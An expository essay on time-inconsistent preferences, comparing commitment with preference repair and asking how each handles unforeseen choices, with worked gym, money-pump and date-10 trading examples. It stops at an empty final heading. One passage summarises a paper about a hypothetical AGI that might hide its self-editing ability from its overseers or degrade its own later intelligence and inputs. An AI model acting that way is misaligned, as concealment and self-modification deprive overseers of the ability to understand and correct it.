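# How commitments made for anticipated decision problems carry over to unforeseen situations

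## Time-inconsistent preferences, commitment and repair

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when it ranks the same future options differently as time passes, despite learning nothing new. For example, a person might want on Monday to start saving on Friday, but on Friday prefer to wait until the next week. Economists use such preferences to explain procrastination and overspending, philosophers argue over whether they are irrational, and computer scientists encounter them in artificial agents that weigh near rewards against distant ones.

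An agent that expects to change its mind can bind itself now to what it wants done later or, if it can, alter the preferences that cause the problem. Both methods can deal with the choices the agent foresees. It is much less clear whether they also deal with choices it did not foresee, and in those cases the two methods may lead to different results.

The inconsistency usually comes from discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the further off it is. Exponential discounting shrinks the weight by the same factor for every step of delay, so a reward t steps away gets the weight γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. Hyperbolic discounting gives it the weight 1/(1+kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. The hyperbolic curve drops sharply at first and then flattens, and a good deal of behavioural research suggests that it describes people and other animals better than the exponential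 one.

### The gym

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) is mainly about how much an observer can infer about preferences from behaviour, but it includes a simple example. An agent can buy a gym membership, which costs 1, or go home. If it buys the membership, it chooses one step later between exercising, which takes effort worth −16, and going home. Exercising brings a benefit worth 30 one step later. Going home is worth 0 and ends the episode. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so a reward has weight 1 now, 1/2 one step away and 1/3 two steps away.

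At the start, buying the membership and then exercising has the value −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent prefers it to going home. One step later, the effort is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so exercising has the value −16 + 30/2 = −1, and the agent prefers to go home. The membership fee is not in the second sum because the agent has already paid it.

| Course of action | Value at the start | Value after buying |
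|---|---|---|
| Go home at once | 0 | – |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, then exercise | 1 | −1 |

The gym, the effort and the benefit are all as the agent expected, but the weight of the benefit relative to the weight of the effort has fallen from 2/3 at the start to 1/2 after the purchase. Exercise is worthwhile only if that ratio is above 16/30, or about 0.53.

The outcome depends on how the agent treats its own later choices. A naive agent works out the best plan from its current position, takes the first step, and then plans again, without asking whether it will keep to the plan. It buys the membership intending to exercise, then goes home instead and loses 1 with no benefit. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and picks the best action given that prediction. It predicts that it would not exercise, so it doesn't buy the membership. A resolute agent follows the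 plan that was best at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises. Skalse and Abate prove that these three ways of choosing are equivalent under exponential discounting.

A naive agent can lose far more than a membership fee. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that cares only about the present step and the next. At each step it can stop and collect a reward or carry on, and the reward for stopping rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. Because the next reward is always slightly better, the agent always carries on and never collects anything, even though nobody has tricked it.

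### Strotz's result

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that only an exponential discount curve rules out all reversals like the gym agent's. Lattimore and Hutter give a short, discrete version of the argument. Suppose that the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is. Then the weight the agent will give tomorrow to a reward on day t+1 equals the weight it gives today to a reward on day t. Suppose also that the agent never changes its mind, whatever rewards are on offer. Then tomorrow's weights must equal today's multiplied by some constant, since otherwise the agent would rank some pair of reward streams differently tomorrow than it does today. It follows that today's weight on day t is a constant times today's weight on day t+1, for every t. Each day of delay therefore shrinks the weight by the same factor, so the discounting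 is exponential.

Preferences can reverse only if the weight on a reward depends on how far away it is. Strotz illustrates this with the pleasure of drinking champagne next 26 September. He may give that pleasure extra weight because the day is close or because it is his birthday. Weight due to closeness grows as the day approaches, while weight due to the birthday stays the same. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is consistent if and only if its weights at each later date are a constant multiple of the weights it had at the first date. Any discount curve, including a hyperbolic one, therefore gives consistent preferences if the agent ties the weights to calendar dates and doesn't restart the curve as time passes. An agent that judges every choice by the weights it gave to future rewards at one starting date practises fixed-date evaluation. An agent with hyperbolic weights can thus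 become consistent without becoming an exponential discounter.

### Binding the agent and changing the agent

A commitment is an arrangement or resolve made now that settles a later choice without changing the underlying preferences. A repair changes the preferences themselves so that they are no longer inconsistent. Either will get the agent to exercise.

Suppose the agent commits itself by signing, along with the membership, a contract to pay 2 if it goes home without exercising. After the purchase, exercising still has the value −1, but going home now has the value −2, so the agent exercises. It would still rather be at home, and would go there if the contract were cancelled. Suppose instead that the agent switches to fixed-date evaluation. After the purchase it still weighs the effort at 1/2 and the benefit at 1/3, as it did at the start, so exercising has the value −8 + 10 = 2 and going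 home has the value 0. This agent wants to exercise and needs no contract. An observer would see the same purchase and the same workout in both cases.

Real commitments often resemble the contract. Strotz took his salary in twelve monthly instalments when he could have had it in nine, and gave up the interest. He called such devices precommitment, and counted insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs with poor returns among them. Some theorists think only such devices count as commitment. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) sets out Jon Elster's view that an agent commits itself by acting now so that fewer options remain open later. For example, a man might take another road home to avoid his favourite bar. Verbeek thinks a decision can commit the man without the detour. On his account, a plan makes going to the bar inadmissible even though the man could still go, and he is rational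 to walk past it partly because he decided to.

The resolute agent commits itself in Verbeek's way, by resolve alone. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) defines it as an agent that assesses complete plans when it adopts one and then carries the plan out, even at later points where deviating would yield more. Strotz thought it irrational to obey a plan merely because it had once been the best one. The dispute continues, but it does not affect the classification. The resolute agent has a commitment because, when it is time to exercise, its current weights still favour going home.

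Skalse and Abate, however, describe their resolute agent as one that sticks to the preferences it had at the start, which sounds more like fixed-date evaluation than keeping a plan. The two descriptions imply the same behaviour in a problem that has been fully laid out beforehand, because a complete plan has an entry for every situation that can arise. They may imply different behaviour in a situation the plan doesn't cover, where the agent has no planned action to carry out but can still use its starting weights.

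Strotz came close to the contrast between commitment and repair when he asked how people become thrifty. He supposed that most of us start out overvaluing the near future and that parents and society train us out of it. In some people the training changes their tastes, so precommitment does not appeal to them. Others only learn to behave consistently. They still overvalue the near future and sometimes act on it, which was how Strotz explained splurges and binges. He had no data for this account, but it suggests a testable prediction that people who have only learned to behave consistently should lapse in a way that people whose tastes have changed do not.

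### An agent that can edit itself

Economists have written mostly about binding, perhaps because people have little power to rewrite their preferences at will. A computer program might have more. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broad, at least human-level ability, that multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1+t). The example has the same structure as the second half of the gym problem. On Monday the system prefers 30 on Wednesday, which it values at 10, to 16 on Tuesday, which it values at 8. On Tuesday it prefers the 16, because it now values the 30 at only 15.

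They describe two ways the system can respond. It can modify its later preferences, replacing the weight 1/(1+t) with 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of periods since the modification. Because m grows by one each period, the weight on any given date stays the same, so this formula expresses fixed-date evaluation. Alternatively, the system can keep its preferences and restrict its later options. In both cases, it acts because the later choice is bad by its current preferences, and it has as much reason to prevent that choice as it would if another agent were about to make it.

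Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why such a system might bind itself rather than repair its preferences. Its designers may have locked its preferences, perhaps believing they had got them right. It may dislike altering itself, or be able to bind itself easily enough that alteration is unnecessary. It may want to hide from its overseers that it can alter itself, or have something more urgent to do first. Their last reason is odd but valid. The formula for fixed-date evaluation needs a reliable count of elapsed time, which a system that expects to travel near the speed of light or close to a black hole cannot take for granted.

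The paper suggests drastic ways for the system to bind itself. It might reduce its own later intelligence or corrupt the information that will reach it, so that it later finds it safer to defer to the earlier, better-informed plan. Miller and Yampolskiy add that this fails if the later situations are too varied for the system to specify in advance what to do in each. They make no such reservation about the changed formula, which assigns a weight to any reward at any date, so nobody has to list the situations. This reasoning concerns a system that does not exist, and it assumes that the system could edit its preferences precisely and without side effects. The difference between a list of instructions and a rule for weighing rewards does not depend on that assumption.

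### Money pumps and the word "unexploitable"

The standard objection to inconsistent preferences is that they leave an agent open to exploitation. A money pump is a series of trades that is certain to leave the agent worse off, even though the agent finds each trade acceptable when it is offered. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the original example, in which a professor prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean charges him $20 for each swap, and after three swaps he has his original contract back and has lost $60. The professor holds these circular preferences all at the same time. Philosophers have made similar arguments against other departures from standard theory, including preferences with gaps, where the agent neither ranks two options nor regards them as equal.

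Time-inconsistent preferences can also expose an agent to a pump. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example with a naive consumer who consumes over three days. She values each day's consumption by its logarithm and gives every later day half the weight of the present one. She also wrongly believes that tomorrow she will weigh the second and third days equally, as she does today. A trader makes her two offers, and she judges each one to leave her no worse off when she accepts it.

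| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she starts with | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| After the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |

The first trade evens out her consumption across days 2 and 3, which she prefers on day 1. On day 2 she wants more immediately, so she accepts a trade that shifts consumption back to that day. She ends up with less on every day than she started with, and the trader keeps the difference.

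Whether the pump works depends on the consumer's foresight and on the market. If she is sophisticated, she foresees the second trade, and the trader can do no better than leave her with 3, 2 and 1. A naive consumer is also safe if several traders compete for her business. She still trades twice, to 3, 1.5 and 1.5 and then back to 3, 2 and 1, but competition improves the prices and she loses nothing. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007) proves a general version of this result for competitive markets. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson 2004) adds that pumps become plausible again when trading is costly, but only against agents who mispredict their own behaviour.

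So the same woman with the same preferences is exploitable when she faces a monopolist and safe in a competitive market. An agent is called unexploitable when no money pump works against it in a stated set of decision problems, but one may work in a larger set. *Money Pump with Foresight* shows that an agent with circular preferences can use foresight to defeat the standard pump, but not a second pump run by a more persistent exploiter. When someone shows that an agent has made itself unexploitable by binding itself, the result covers the problems that the agent planned for. It may hold more widely, but that takes a further argument.

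Avoiding exploitation also does not guarantee a good outcome. In another of Laibson's examples, a sophisticated consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three successive days and trades in a competitive market until she holds 3, 2 and 1. She has not been money-pumped, since she has more on the first day than she began with. Yet by her preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off without the market. Laibson remarks that a well-designed commitment could prevent this, but that it would have to be complicated enough to allow for events the model leaves out, and that irreversible contracts are risky.

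### Unlikely events and unconceived ones

A model can leave out events that the agent has thought of and events that it has not, and an ordinary contract clause can cover only the first kind. If the gym agent thinks there is one chance in a hundred that a burst pipe will close the building, it can add a clause to its contract that requires a run in the park if the gym closes. It could write such a clause even for an event to which it gave no chance at all, as long as it could describe the event. An agent that is unaware of an event has not conceived of it at all, and so cannot write a clause for it.

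Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, offer a way to distinguish an event a person has dismissed from one she has never thought of. Telling her that the event might or might not happen gives her no information about how likely it is, so it should not move her if she has already considered the event and dismissed it. If she had never thought of it, she may change her decision. They also distinguish ignorance that a person is aware of from ignorance that he is not. A basketball fan who has forgotten how Vancouver did against Sacramento knows that he does not know. If it has never occurred to him that the league might set up a team in Toulouse, he does not know whether it will, and he is unaware that he does not know.

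An unforeseen event is different from one with a very small probability. Dekel and colleagues observe that short contracts have an advantage over long ones because the near future is easier to anticipate. If unforeseen events were only events with probability zero, the parties to a long contract would see no drawback in leaving them out, and this advantage would vanish. Unforeseen events can also be ordinary ones that the parties could often have thought of with more time. People writing real contracts deal with this by assigning broad rights instead of specifying an action for every case, and an agent could likewise add a catch-all clause to its plan. Such a clause may cover the new case, but the agent will have written it without comparing the options that the case presents.

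Strotz thought that people do not commit themselves more often because they face risk and uncertainty about both their future tastes and their future opportunities. They accept some loss to keep their options open, which is sensible for someone who knows roughly what might happen, or at least knows that surprises are likely. This does not settle what an agent should do when it has already made a commitment and then undergoes awareness growth, that is, comes to conceive of an option, state or outcome that it had not conceived of before.

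Suppose that seven steps after the start, the gym agent gets an unforeseen offer of a course of lessons that takes an effort of 8 now and brings a benefit of 14 one step later. Under unrepaired hyperbolic weights, the lessons are worth −8 + 14/2 = −1, and the agent declines. Under the weights it held at the start, they are worth −8/8 + 14/9, or about 0.56, and it accepts. An agent repaired by fixed-date evaluation therefore takes the lessons. The bound agent's contract mentions only the gym, so it doesn't settle what that agent does. The agent might fall back on its unrepaired weights, or it might treat the contract as evidence of what it meant to do in cases like this one. If nothing unforeseen ever happens, both agents buy their memberships and exercise, and it may be impossible to tell which is bound and which is repaired.

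## What a committed agent does when a choice falls outside its plan

Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, defines a plan as a detailed specification of how to choose at every point that the agent can reach by following it. Such a plan does not cover an offer that the agent had not conceived of when making it. Verbeek also takes from the philosopher Edward McClennen the requirement of dynamic consistency, under which a plan that is acceptable at the start should stay acceptable while the agent carries it out. Verbeek adds in a footnote that this requirement is plausible only if nothing unforeseen changes the agent's information along the way, since an agent that had known more might never have adopted the plan.

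A choice missing from the plan is a particular problem for a resolute agent. McClennen describes a further requirement, separability, under which an agent should continue with a plan only if it would choose the same continuation when planning anew from that point. Resolute agents do well in the standard examples because they reject separability and carry on with a plan they would not now adopt. When the plan doesn't cover a choice, such an agent has to decide afresh, and unless it has repaired its preferences, it decides with that day's weights. A commitment to an objective may cover more choices than a list of actions does, but the simplest case is a plan that does not mention the new choice.

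### An offer at date 10

The figures in this example are illustrative. An agent weights a reward t dates away by 1/(1+t). At date 0 it committed to a decision for every choice it foresaw. At date 10 it faces a choice it did not foresee, between 10 units at date 12 and 15 units at date 13.

| Date of judgement | 10 units at date 12 | 15 units at date 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (had it known of the offer) | 0.77 | 1.07 |
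| 10 | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| 11 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 7.5 |

The agent prefers the 15 at date 10, is indifferent at date 11, and prefers the 10 at date 12. This is the same reversal the gym agent showed, and nothing the agent did at date 0 prevents it.

A trader can profit from it. Suppose the agent starts with a claim to the 10. At date 10 the trader offers to swap it for a claim to the 15, for a fee of 0.4 payable at once. The 15 is worth 0.42 more to the agent than the 10, so the agent pays. At date 12 the trader offers to reverse the swap for a fee of 2. The agent can now have 8 units immediately, after the fee, or keep its claim to the 15, which is worth 7.5 to it, so it pays again. It ends up with the 10 units it would have received without trading, minus both fees.

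If the agent had adopted fixed-date evaluation at date 0, it would have accepted the swap into the 15 and refused the swap back. At date 12 it would still have valued the 15 at 1.07 and the 10, after the fee, at 8/13, or 0.62.

The example assumes that the agent cannot borrow. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate i will discount money exponentially, by 1/(1+i) per period, because it can convert a later sum into a sooner one at that rate. If the units were money and the agent could borrow at 5 per cent per period, it could hold the 15 at date 12 and borrow 14.29 against it, so it would not pay to have 10 instead. The pump works only if the agent cannot trade the rewards at a going rate, as with rest, effort or pleasure, or if it has no access to credit. Laibson's consumer was safe in a competitive market for a similar reason.

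### Binding again

One reply is that the agent should make another commitment at date 10. It has a motive to do so, because the later choice is bad by its present weights. Miller and Yampolskiy show how easily a person can improvise a commitment. Someone who expects to put off cleaning a room again tomorrow can promise to pay a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty.

Suppose, then, that at date 10 the agent foresees the offer to swap back and how it will respond.

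| What the agent does | What it ends with | Value at date 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its claim to the 10 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Swaps into the 15, then swaps back | 10, less both fees | 2.27 |
| Swaps into the 15 and binds itself to keep it | 15, less 0.4 | 3.35 |

If binding is free, the agent swaps and binds itself. This gains it less than 0.02 over keeping the 10, so if binding costs more than the gain, the agent does better to keep the 10. Either way there is no money pump, because the trader collects at most the fee of 0.4 and the agent keeps the claim it paid for.

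Binding oneself often costs something. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004), which presents an economic model of self-imposed rules, reviews evidence that people pay for restraint. When people considered borrowing for a purchase presented as a pleasure, they preferred shorter repayment terms, even at a premium. The agent at date 10 would have to find a much cheaper way to bind itself at short notice.

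Foresight is thus enough to stop this particular pump, with or without binding, but it is not always enough. Suppose the agent instead starts with the claim to the 15 and learns at date 10 that the trader will return at date 12 and offer the 10 in exchange for the 15 and a fee of 2. If the agent cannot bind itself, it predicts that it will accept. By its weights at date 10, that outcome is worth 2.67, whereas keeping the 15 is worth 3.75, so it would pay up to 1.08 for the trader's promise to stay away. If the trader charges 1, the agent ends up with its original claim, minus 1. A naive agent would not pay for the promise, because it would expect to turn the offer down.

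So the trader succeeds only if the swap back is also unforeseen, or if the agent foresees it but can't bind itself in time. The first condition is less demanding than it sounds. An agent surprised at date 10 may well suspect that more surprises are coming, but the suspicion doesn't tell it what to rule out. It could promise to keep the 15 whatever anybody offers, which would defeat the trader but would also oblige the agent to refuse an offer of 40 units at date 13.

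A new commitment would also be limited even if binding were free and perfectly reliable, because the agent makes it with its weights at date 10, which already differ from those it had at date 0. Suppose the reward at date 12 is 10 units. Under the agent's weights, it prefers to wait for the reward at date 13 only if that reward is larger by more than a fraction 1/(1+n), where n is the number of dates until the sooner reward.

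| Date of judgement | The agent waits if the date-13 reward is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.77 |
| 10 | 13.33 |
| 12 | 20 |

Suppose the unforeseen offer had been 10 units at date 12 or 12 units at date 13. At date 10, the agent would prefer the 10 units and might even bind itself to take them. Under its date-0 weights, however, the 12 units are worth more (0.86 against 0.77). Binding at date 10 would protect the agent from later changes in its preferences, but by then its preferences have already shifted from those it had at date 0. Under fixed-date evaluation from date 0, it would wait for any amount above 10.77 units at date 13, regardless of when the offer appeared.

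### Trading against two plans at once

An agent that makes a new commitment each time it meets an unforeseen situation accumulates commitments made with different weights. It can then incur losses even if it never changes its mind again.

Under the same illustrative weights, a unit at date 13 is worth 13/14, or about 0.93, of a unit at date 12 in a plan made at date 0, but only 3/4 in a plan made at date 10. Suppose that each plan includes an instruction to trade at any price that is favourable by that plan's weights. Under the date-0 plan, the agent buys a date-13 unit from an outsider for 0.92 of a date-12 unit. Under the date-10 plan, it sells a date-13 unit to the same outsider for 0.76. The two date-13 units cancel out, and the outsider has gained 0.16 of a date-12 unit for certain. Both trades can take place on the same day, because the plans already contain the different weights and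 the agent does not have to change its mind between trades.

The gap depends on when the agent made each plan. Under a plan made at date 5, the date-13 unit would be worth 0.89, close to the date-0 figure, while under a plan made at date 12 it would be worth only 0.5. Plans made shortly before the rewards arrive are therefore the most dangerous to combine with old ones. An agent might lose a good deal this way, but its loss on each unit cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest valuations, and its total loss cannot exceed that difference multiplied by the number of units the plans allow it to trade.

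The agent can avoid the loss by netting its plans, which means adding up what they require before it trades with anyone. The two trades together leave it with 0.16 less at date 12 and no more at date 13, which is worse under any positive weights on the two dates. Instead of trading with the outsider, the agent can transfer the date-13 unit from one plan's holdings to the other's, at any internal price between 0.75 and 0.93. Each plan's terms allow the transfer, and the agent as a whole loses nothing.

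Netting requires the agent to consider all its commitments together, but some commitments work because the agent keeps them separate. Bénabou and Tirole describe households that earmark one income for necessities and another for luxuries, or keep the money for food, rent and fun in separate envelopes. In a survey they cite, 37 per cent of respondents set themselves a detailed spending budget, and 45 per cent of those said their spending would rise a great deal without it. If the household moved money between envelopes whenever it calculated that it would be better off doing so, the envelopes would no longer restrain its spending. A locked account or a contract with a third party is even harder to net. The agent may have to choose between keeping its separate commitments effective and protecting itself against a trader who deals with each of them in turn.

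Fixed-date evaluation avoids the problem as long as the agent keeps the same starting date, because the date-13 unit is then worth 13/14 of the date-12 unit at every date. Miller and Yampolskiy's formula for this kind of repair uses a count of elapsed periods. If the agent reset that count at date 10, the date-13 unit would be worth only 3/4 of the date-12 unit, and the outsider could exploit the agent again. A repaired agent has no reason to reset the count, since its weights at date 10 already agree with those at date 0, but it could end up with two counts by accident. In one of the paper's examples, an artificial general intelligence sends a copy of itself to another solar system at high speed. Less time passes for the copy, so when it returns it may prefer different trade-offs from the original. An outsider could then trade between the copy and the original just as he could between the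 two plans.

### Whether the agent can rely on a new commitment

The discussion so far has assumed that a new commitment works as intended whenever the agent can make one. This is reasonable for a device with outside force, such as the $1,000 promise. But an agent with two dates' notice may have only its own resolve, and Miller and Yampolskiy observe that an agent with time-inconsistent preferences cannot automatically trust itself to carry out its present plans. Verbeek, using a term from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, calls a plan performable if the agent will have no reason to deviate once it has begun. The plan to swap into the 15 and keep it is performable only if something at date 12 makes up for the difference between 10 and 7.5.

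The example shows roughly how much the agent needs to trust its resolve. Suppose the swap into the 15 is free, but the trader will still charge 2 to swap back. At date 10, a resolve that holds is worth 3.75 to the agent, a resolve that fails is worth 2.67, and keeping the 10 is worth 3.33. The agent should rely on its resolve only if it thinks the resolve is at least 62 per cent likely to hold. If the swap into the 15 costs 0.4, the threshold rises to about 98 per cent.

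The psychiatrist George Ainslie has long argued that people treat a present choice as a test case for similar choices later, which could explain what makes a resolve hold. In *Willpower with and without effort* (2021), he calls the result intertemporal bargaining. If giving in today leads a person to expect that she will give in next time too, she has more at stake today than the immediate reward.

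Hyperbolic weights make this possible, as the date-12 choice shows. Taken alone, the 10 is worth 10 to the agent at date 12, and the 15 is worth 7.5. Suppose the agent will face eight such choices, two dates apart, starting at date 12. At that date, always taking the 10 is worth 20.22 and always waiting for the 15 is worth 20.38. With only seven choices, always taking the 10 would still be worth more. But the best option is to take the 10 now and wait on every later occasion, which is worth 22.88. The series therefore gives the agent a reason to wait at date 12 only if it believes that taking the 10 now would lead it to take the 10 on every later occasion too.

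Bénabou and Tirole report an experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001). For each participant, the experimenters found two sums such that the person preferred the smaller today to the larger in six days, but preferred the larger when both were delayed by another ten days. They then told participants, truthfully, that the same choice would come up again in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and that they could choose freely each time. This information alone led 33 per cent to switch to the larger sum. When the experimenters also suggested that the present choice was the best guide to later ones, 46 per cent switched, though the difference was not statistically significant. When participants had to choose once for the whole series, 84 per cent switched. Seeing the choices as linked evidently helps some people wait for the larger sum, but binding them to a single choice helps far more.

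This kind of bargain works poorly for an unforeseen choice, because the agent can easily treat that choice as an exception. Ainslie allows that people can make exceptions to their rules, such as smoking a cigarette on a birthday, as long as they can tell these from excuses that would come up too often. If the agent regards the date-12 decision as a one-off, it compares 10 with 7.5 and takes the 10, whatever its record on other matters.

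Bénabou and Tirole turn the idea into a model in which a person protects her reputation with herself. She faces temptation in each of two periods. First she decides whether to attempt restraint at all or take an immediate payoff a. If she attempts it, she can persevere, at a cost c for a later benefit B, or give up and receive a smaller benefit b. Her will is either strong or weak, and she finds out which only in the heat of the moment. Afterwards she cannot recall how the craving felt, so she has to judge her will by what she did. If ρ is the probability she gives to having a strong will, then in the second period she attempts restraint only if

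ρ(B − c) + (1 − ρ)b ≥ a/γ,

where γ is at most 1, and a lower γ means a stronger pull from the immediate payoff. This resembles the 62 per cent threshold in the date-10 example, with one difference. Here the person's confidence depends on her earlier conduct.

A weak-willed person may therefore persevere in the first period to avoid a lapse that she would remember, then give in during the second because she has no later choices to protect. If she lapses in the first period and remembers it, she doesn't try to resist in the second. If her confidence is too low at the start, she never tests her will and so never gains evidence that might have raised it. For the agent at date 10, resolve is therefore weakest when the new choice has no later choices to protect, and an agent that has never relied on resolve has no grounds for relying on it now.

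In the model, if strict parents or rigid rules force a person to persevere in the first period, she learns nothing about her will from her conduct and enters the second period with her confidence unchanged. This does no harm to people who were already confident, but people of middling confidence lose a chance to build trust in themselves and later seek outside constraints. Similarly, an agent that went to the gym only because of a penalty clause would have no reason, even after years of perfect attendance, to think that it could keep a resolve about something the clause did not mention.

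Suppose that keeping a commitment is sometimes so unusually burdensome that giving in would be sensible. If a person can later recall reliably whether the circumstances were special, and is confident enough, she can keep a flexible rule that allows for exceptions. If she can never tell real exceptions from invented ones, the flexible rule breaks down, and under any remaining rule she at least sometimes gives in under ordinary circumstances, holds out when she shouldn't, or both. An unforeseen choice is a genuine special case, but unless the agent records why it made an exception, the exception may weaken its trust in its other commitments.

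Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether self-reputation is what gives personal rules their force, though they regard the Kirby and Guastello experiment as support for a closely related effect. Their mechanism also depends on imperfect memory. The agent in the date-10 example knows its weights exactly, so it can work out that it will prefer the 10 at date 12, and it can learn nothing more about its will from its past conduct. The alternative explanation for such an agent assumes that the choices go on forever and that the agent keeps to a pattern because it expects one lapse to set off others. Bénabou and Tirole set this approach aside partly because it allows infinitely many stable patterns without determining which one the agent will follow.

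Some of those patterns are bad. *Agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria*, a LessWrong post, treats an agent as a succession of instances, each of which chooses based on what has happened and what it expects its successors to do. One informal example is Dean, who stays up late every night because he doesn't believe he would work hard the next day even if he went to bed early. In the formal example, every instance predicts its successors correctly and chooses the best action given that prediction, yet the agent gets less than it could. It sticks to a poor routine because it expects its successors to punish any departure forever. The post concedes that this threat may not be credible, since an instance that departed from the routine might not be punished.

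The instances in this example all share one reward function with ordinary discounting, so their distrust does not come from preference reversals, and correcting the discount curve would not by itself remove it. The correction does help the agent at date 10 considerably, because fixed-date evaluation gives the agent its own reason to keep the 15 at date 12, and keeping it doesn't depend on later choices. Distrust can persist in problems where the value of acting well today depends on acting well tomorrow and the agent expects not to act well tomorrow.

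The post conjectures that a shared identity could replace all this mutual prediction. On this view, a recovering alcoholic refuses a drink because sobriety has become part of who she is, without calculating how a lapse would change her expectations. The post offers no proof, and identity might not give much guidance on an entirely new kind of choice. Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner (2024), in *Cooperating with yourself*, instead model a saver whose successive selves follow a moral principle towards one another, such as the Golden Rule. Such a principle could apply to an unforeseen choice and would need no track record, but it would still have to motivate the agent at date 12, when the 10 units are available to take.

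### When the inconsistency returns

The inconsistency affects behaviour again whenever no commitment stands in the way. For weights of 1/(1+t), the range of offers that will cause a reversal has a simple form. Let the agent choose at date s between x units at date T and y units at date T+d, with a chance to change its mind at date T. It prefers the later reward at first and the sooner one in the end exactly when

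1 + d/(1+T−s) < y/x < 1 + d.

In the date-10 example, the bounds are 1.33 and 2, and the offer of 15 against 10 gives a ratio of 1.5. The agent will act on the reversal if its earlier commitments do not settle the choice, it makes no new commitment that holds, and it cannot exchange one reward for the other at a market rate. It need not lose anything to a trader. A sophisticated agent that holds the 10 can keep it, although it then forgoes the 15 it preferred at date 10.

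The reversal causes the agent a sure loss only if a trader can also charge for it. He can do so if the agent fails to foresee the return trade or its own response to it, or if the agent foresees the trade but has no cheaper way to prevent it than the trader's own promise. A resolve counts as a way to prevent the trade only if the agent is confident enough to rely on it and then keeps it. Losses between plans made at different dates don't require a later reversal. They require two plans in force at once that value the same pair of dates differently, a trader with access to both, and an agent that does not net them against each other.

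## How the wording of a commitment decides which new cases it covers

An agent can word a commitment in at least three ways. First, it can list acts for the situations it foresees, as the gym agent's contract does. When a new choice is missing from the list, the agent falls back on its current weights, and the old inconsistency can return. Second, it can adopt a rule that applies to any situation with certain features, even if the agent would not have wanted the rule to apply there. Third, it can adopt an objective, such as fixed-date evaluation, and resolve to do whatever scores best by it. This covers any new case in which the agent can put a value on the outcomes.

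Any of these would get the gym agent to exercise. Its rule might be to accept an effort if and only if the benefit one step later is at least 1.5 times the effort. That ratio comes from the agent's starting weights, and exercise easily meets it. The first row of the table is the unforeseen offer of lessons at date 7, and the other two rows are new offers.

| Offer at date 7 | List | Rule | Starting weights |
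|---|---|---|---|
| Effort 8, then benefit 14 | No entry | Accept | Accept (0.56) |
| Effort 10, then benefit 13 | No entry | Refuse | Accept (0.19) |
| Effort 8, then benefit 14, then a strained back worth −10 | No entry | Accept | Refuse (−0.44) |

The rule is too strict about the second offer because the ratio that the starting weights require falls from 1.5 for an effort at date 1 to 9/8 for an effort at date 7. It allows the third offer because it ignores anything that happens more than one step later. Neither fault shows up at the gym, where all three wordings lead to the same workout. For the same reason, it can be hard to tell which form a person has adopted or an AI system has acquired in training.

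Wording a commitment to cover more cases does not strengthen the agent's resolve. If an agent only resolves to choose by its starting weights, the resolution constrains it without correcting the fault that made the constraint necessary, so the agent takes the lessons only if its resolve holds.

### A commitment to be someone's friend

Many human commitments are vaguer than any of these. In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the philosopher Adrian Piper considers Phoebe, whose sick friend Timothy needs to get to the hospital. Phoebe could drive him herself or pay a limousine service, and when the time comes she is inclined to pay, because that is less of a burden on her overall. Piper holds that she should drive him, whether she had already resolved to do so or had never thought about it, because she committed herself earlier to being Timothy's friend, and a paid car would only remind him that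 she was not there.

In a footnote that Piper discusses, McClennen left open whether an agent should take into account what it would have resolved if it had considered the matter. Piper turns this into a general requirement that every choice be one that an earlier resolution could have produced. McClennen defends resolute choice on practical grounds, since an agent's earlier and later selves can both lose by fighting over a plan. Piper thinks resolute choice is justified even when it doesn't benefit the agent, because an agent needs a coherent self before it can have preferences at all.

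Phoebe's friendship counts as a commitment only if it settles her choice without changing her underlying preferences. Those preferences do seem to survive, since she still leans towards the limousine and, on Piper's account, drives because she ranks that inclination below her earlier choices. If friendship had made her prefer to drive, it would be a repair rather than a commitment. Real friendships presumably both commit people and change some of their preferences.

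It is less clear that the friendship settles the choice. Piper asks whether the limousine is consistent with what Phoebe would earlier have chosen and answers "probably not". That answer is a judgement about what friendship involves, and it might change if Phoebe were a nervous driver or the car came with a nurse. The person making the judgement would also rather not drive.

Piper raises a similar difficulty about Kant, who rejected the maxim of escaping a predicament by a false promise because it could not be a universal law. Piper replies that one can always reword the maxim. Making a false promise to an armed robber seems acceptable as a general practice, but less so if the description mentions that the robber's family is starving and the victim has several bank accounts. Piper thinks McClennen avoids this problem because his principle, that earlier choices should regulate later ones,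 is general. But that principle doesn't determine how to describe the earlier choice. Phoebe can describe hers as a commitment to be with Timothy when he is ill or as a commitment to see that he gets care, and only the first description rules out the limousine. The friendship is still a commitment, since it rules out leaving him to find his own way, but it settles some new cases and only narrows the options in others.

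Piper also limits the requirement to cases without "changes in circumstances or additional information". If Phoebe had never heard of limousine services, learning about them would be additional information, and on a strict reading her earlier commitment would no longer govern her choice. On that reading, the requirement covers only cases she could have worked out from what she already knew. That is still a large class, since it includes everything she would have thought of with more time.

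### A central bank's rule

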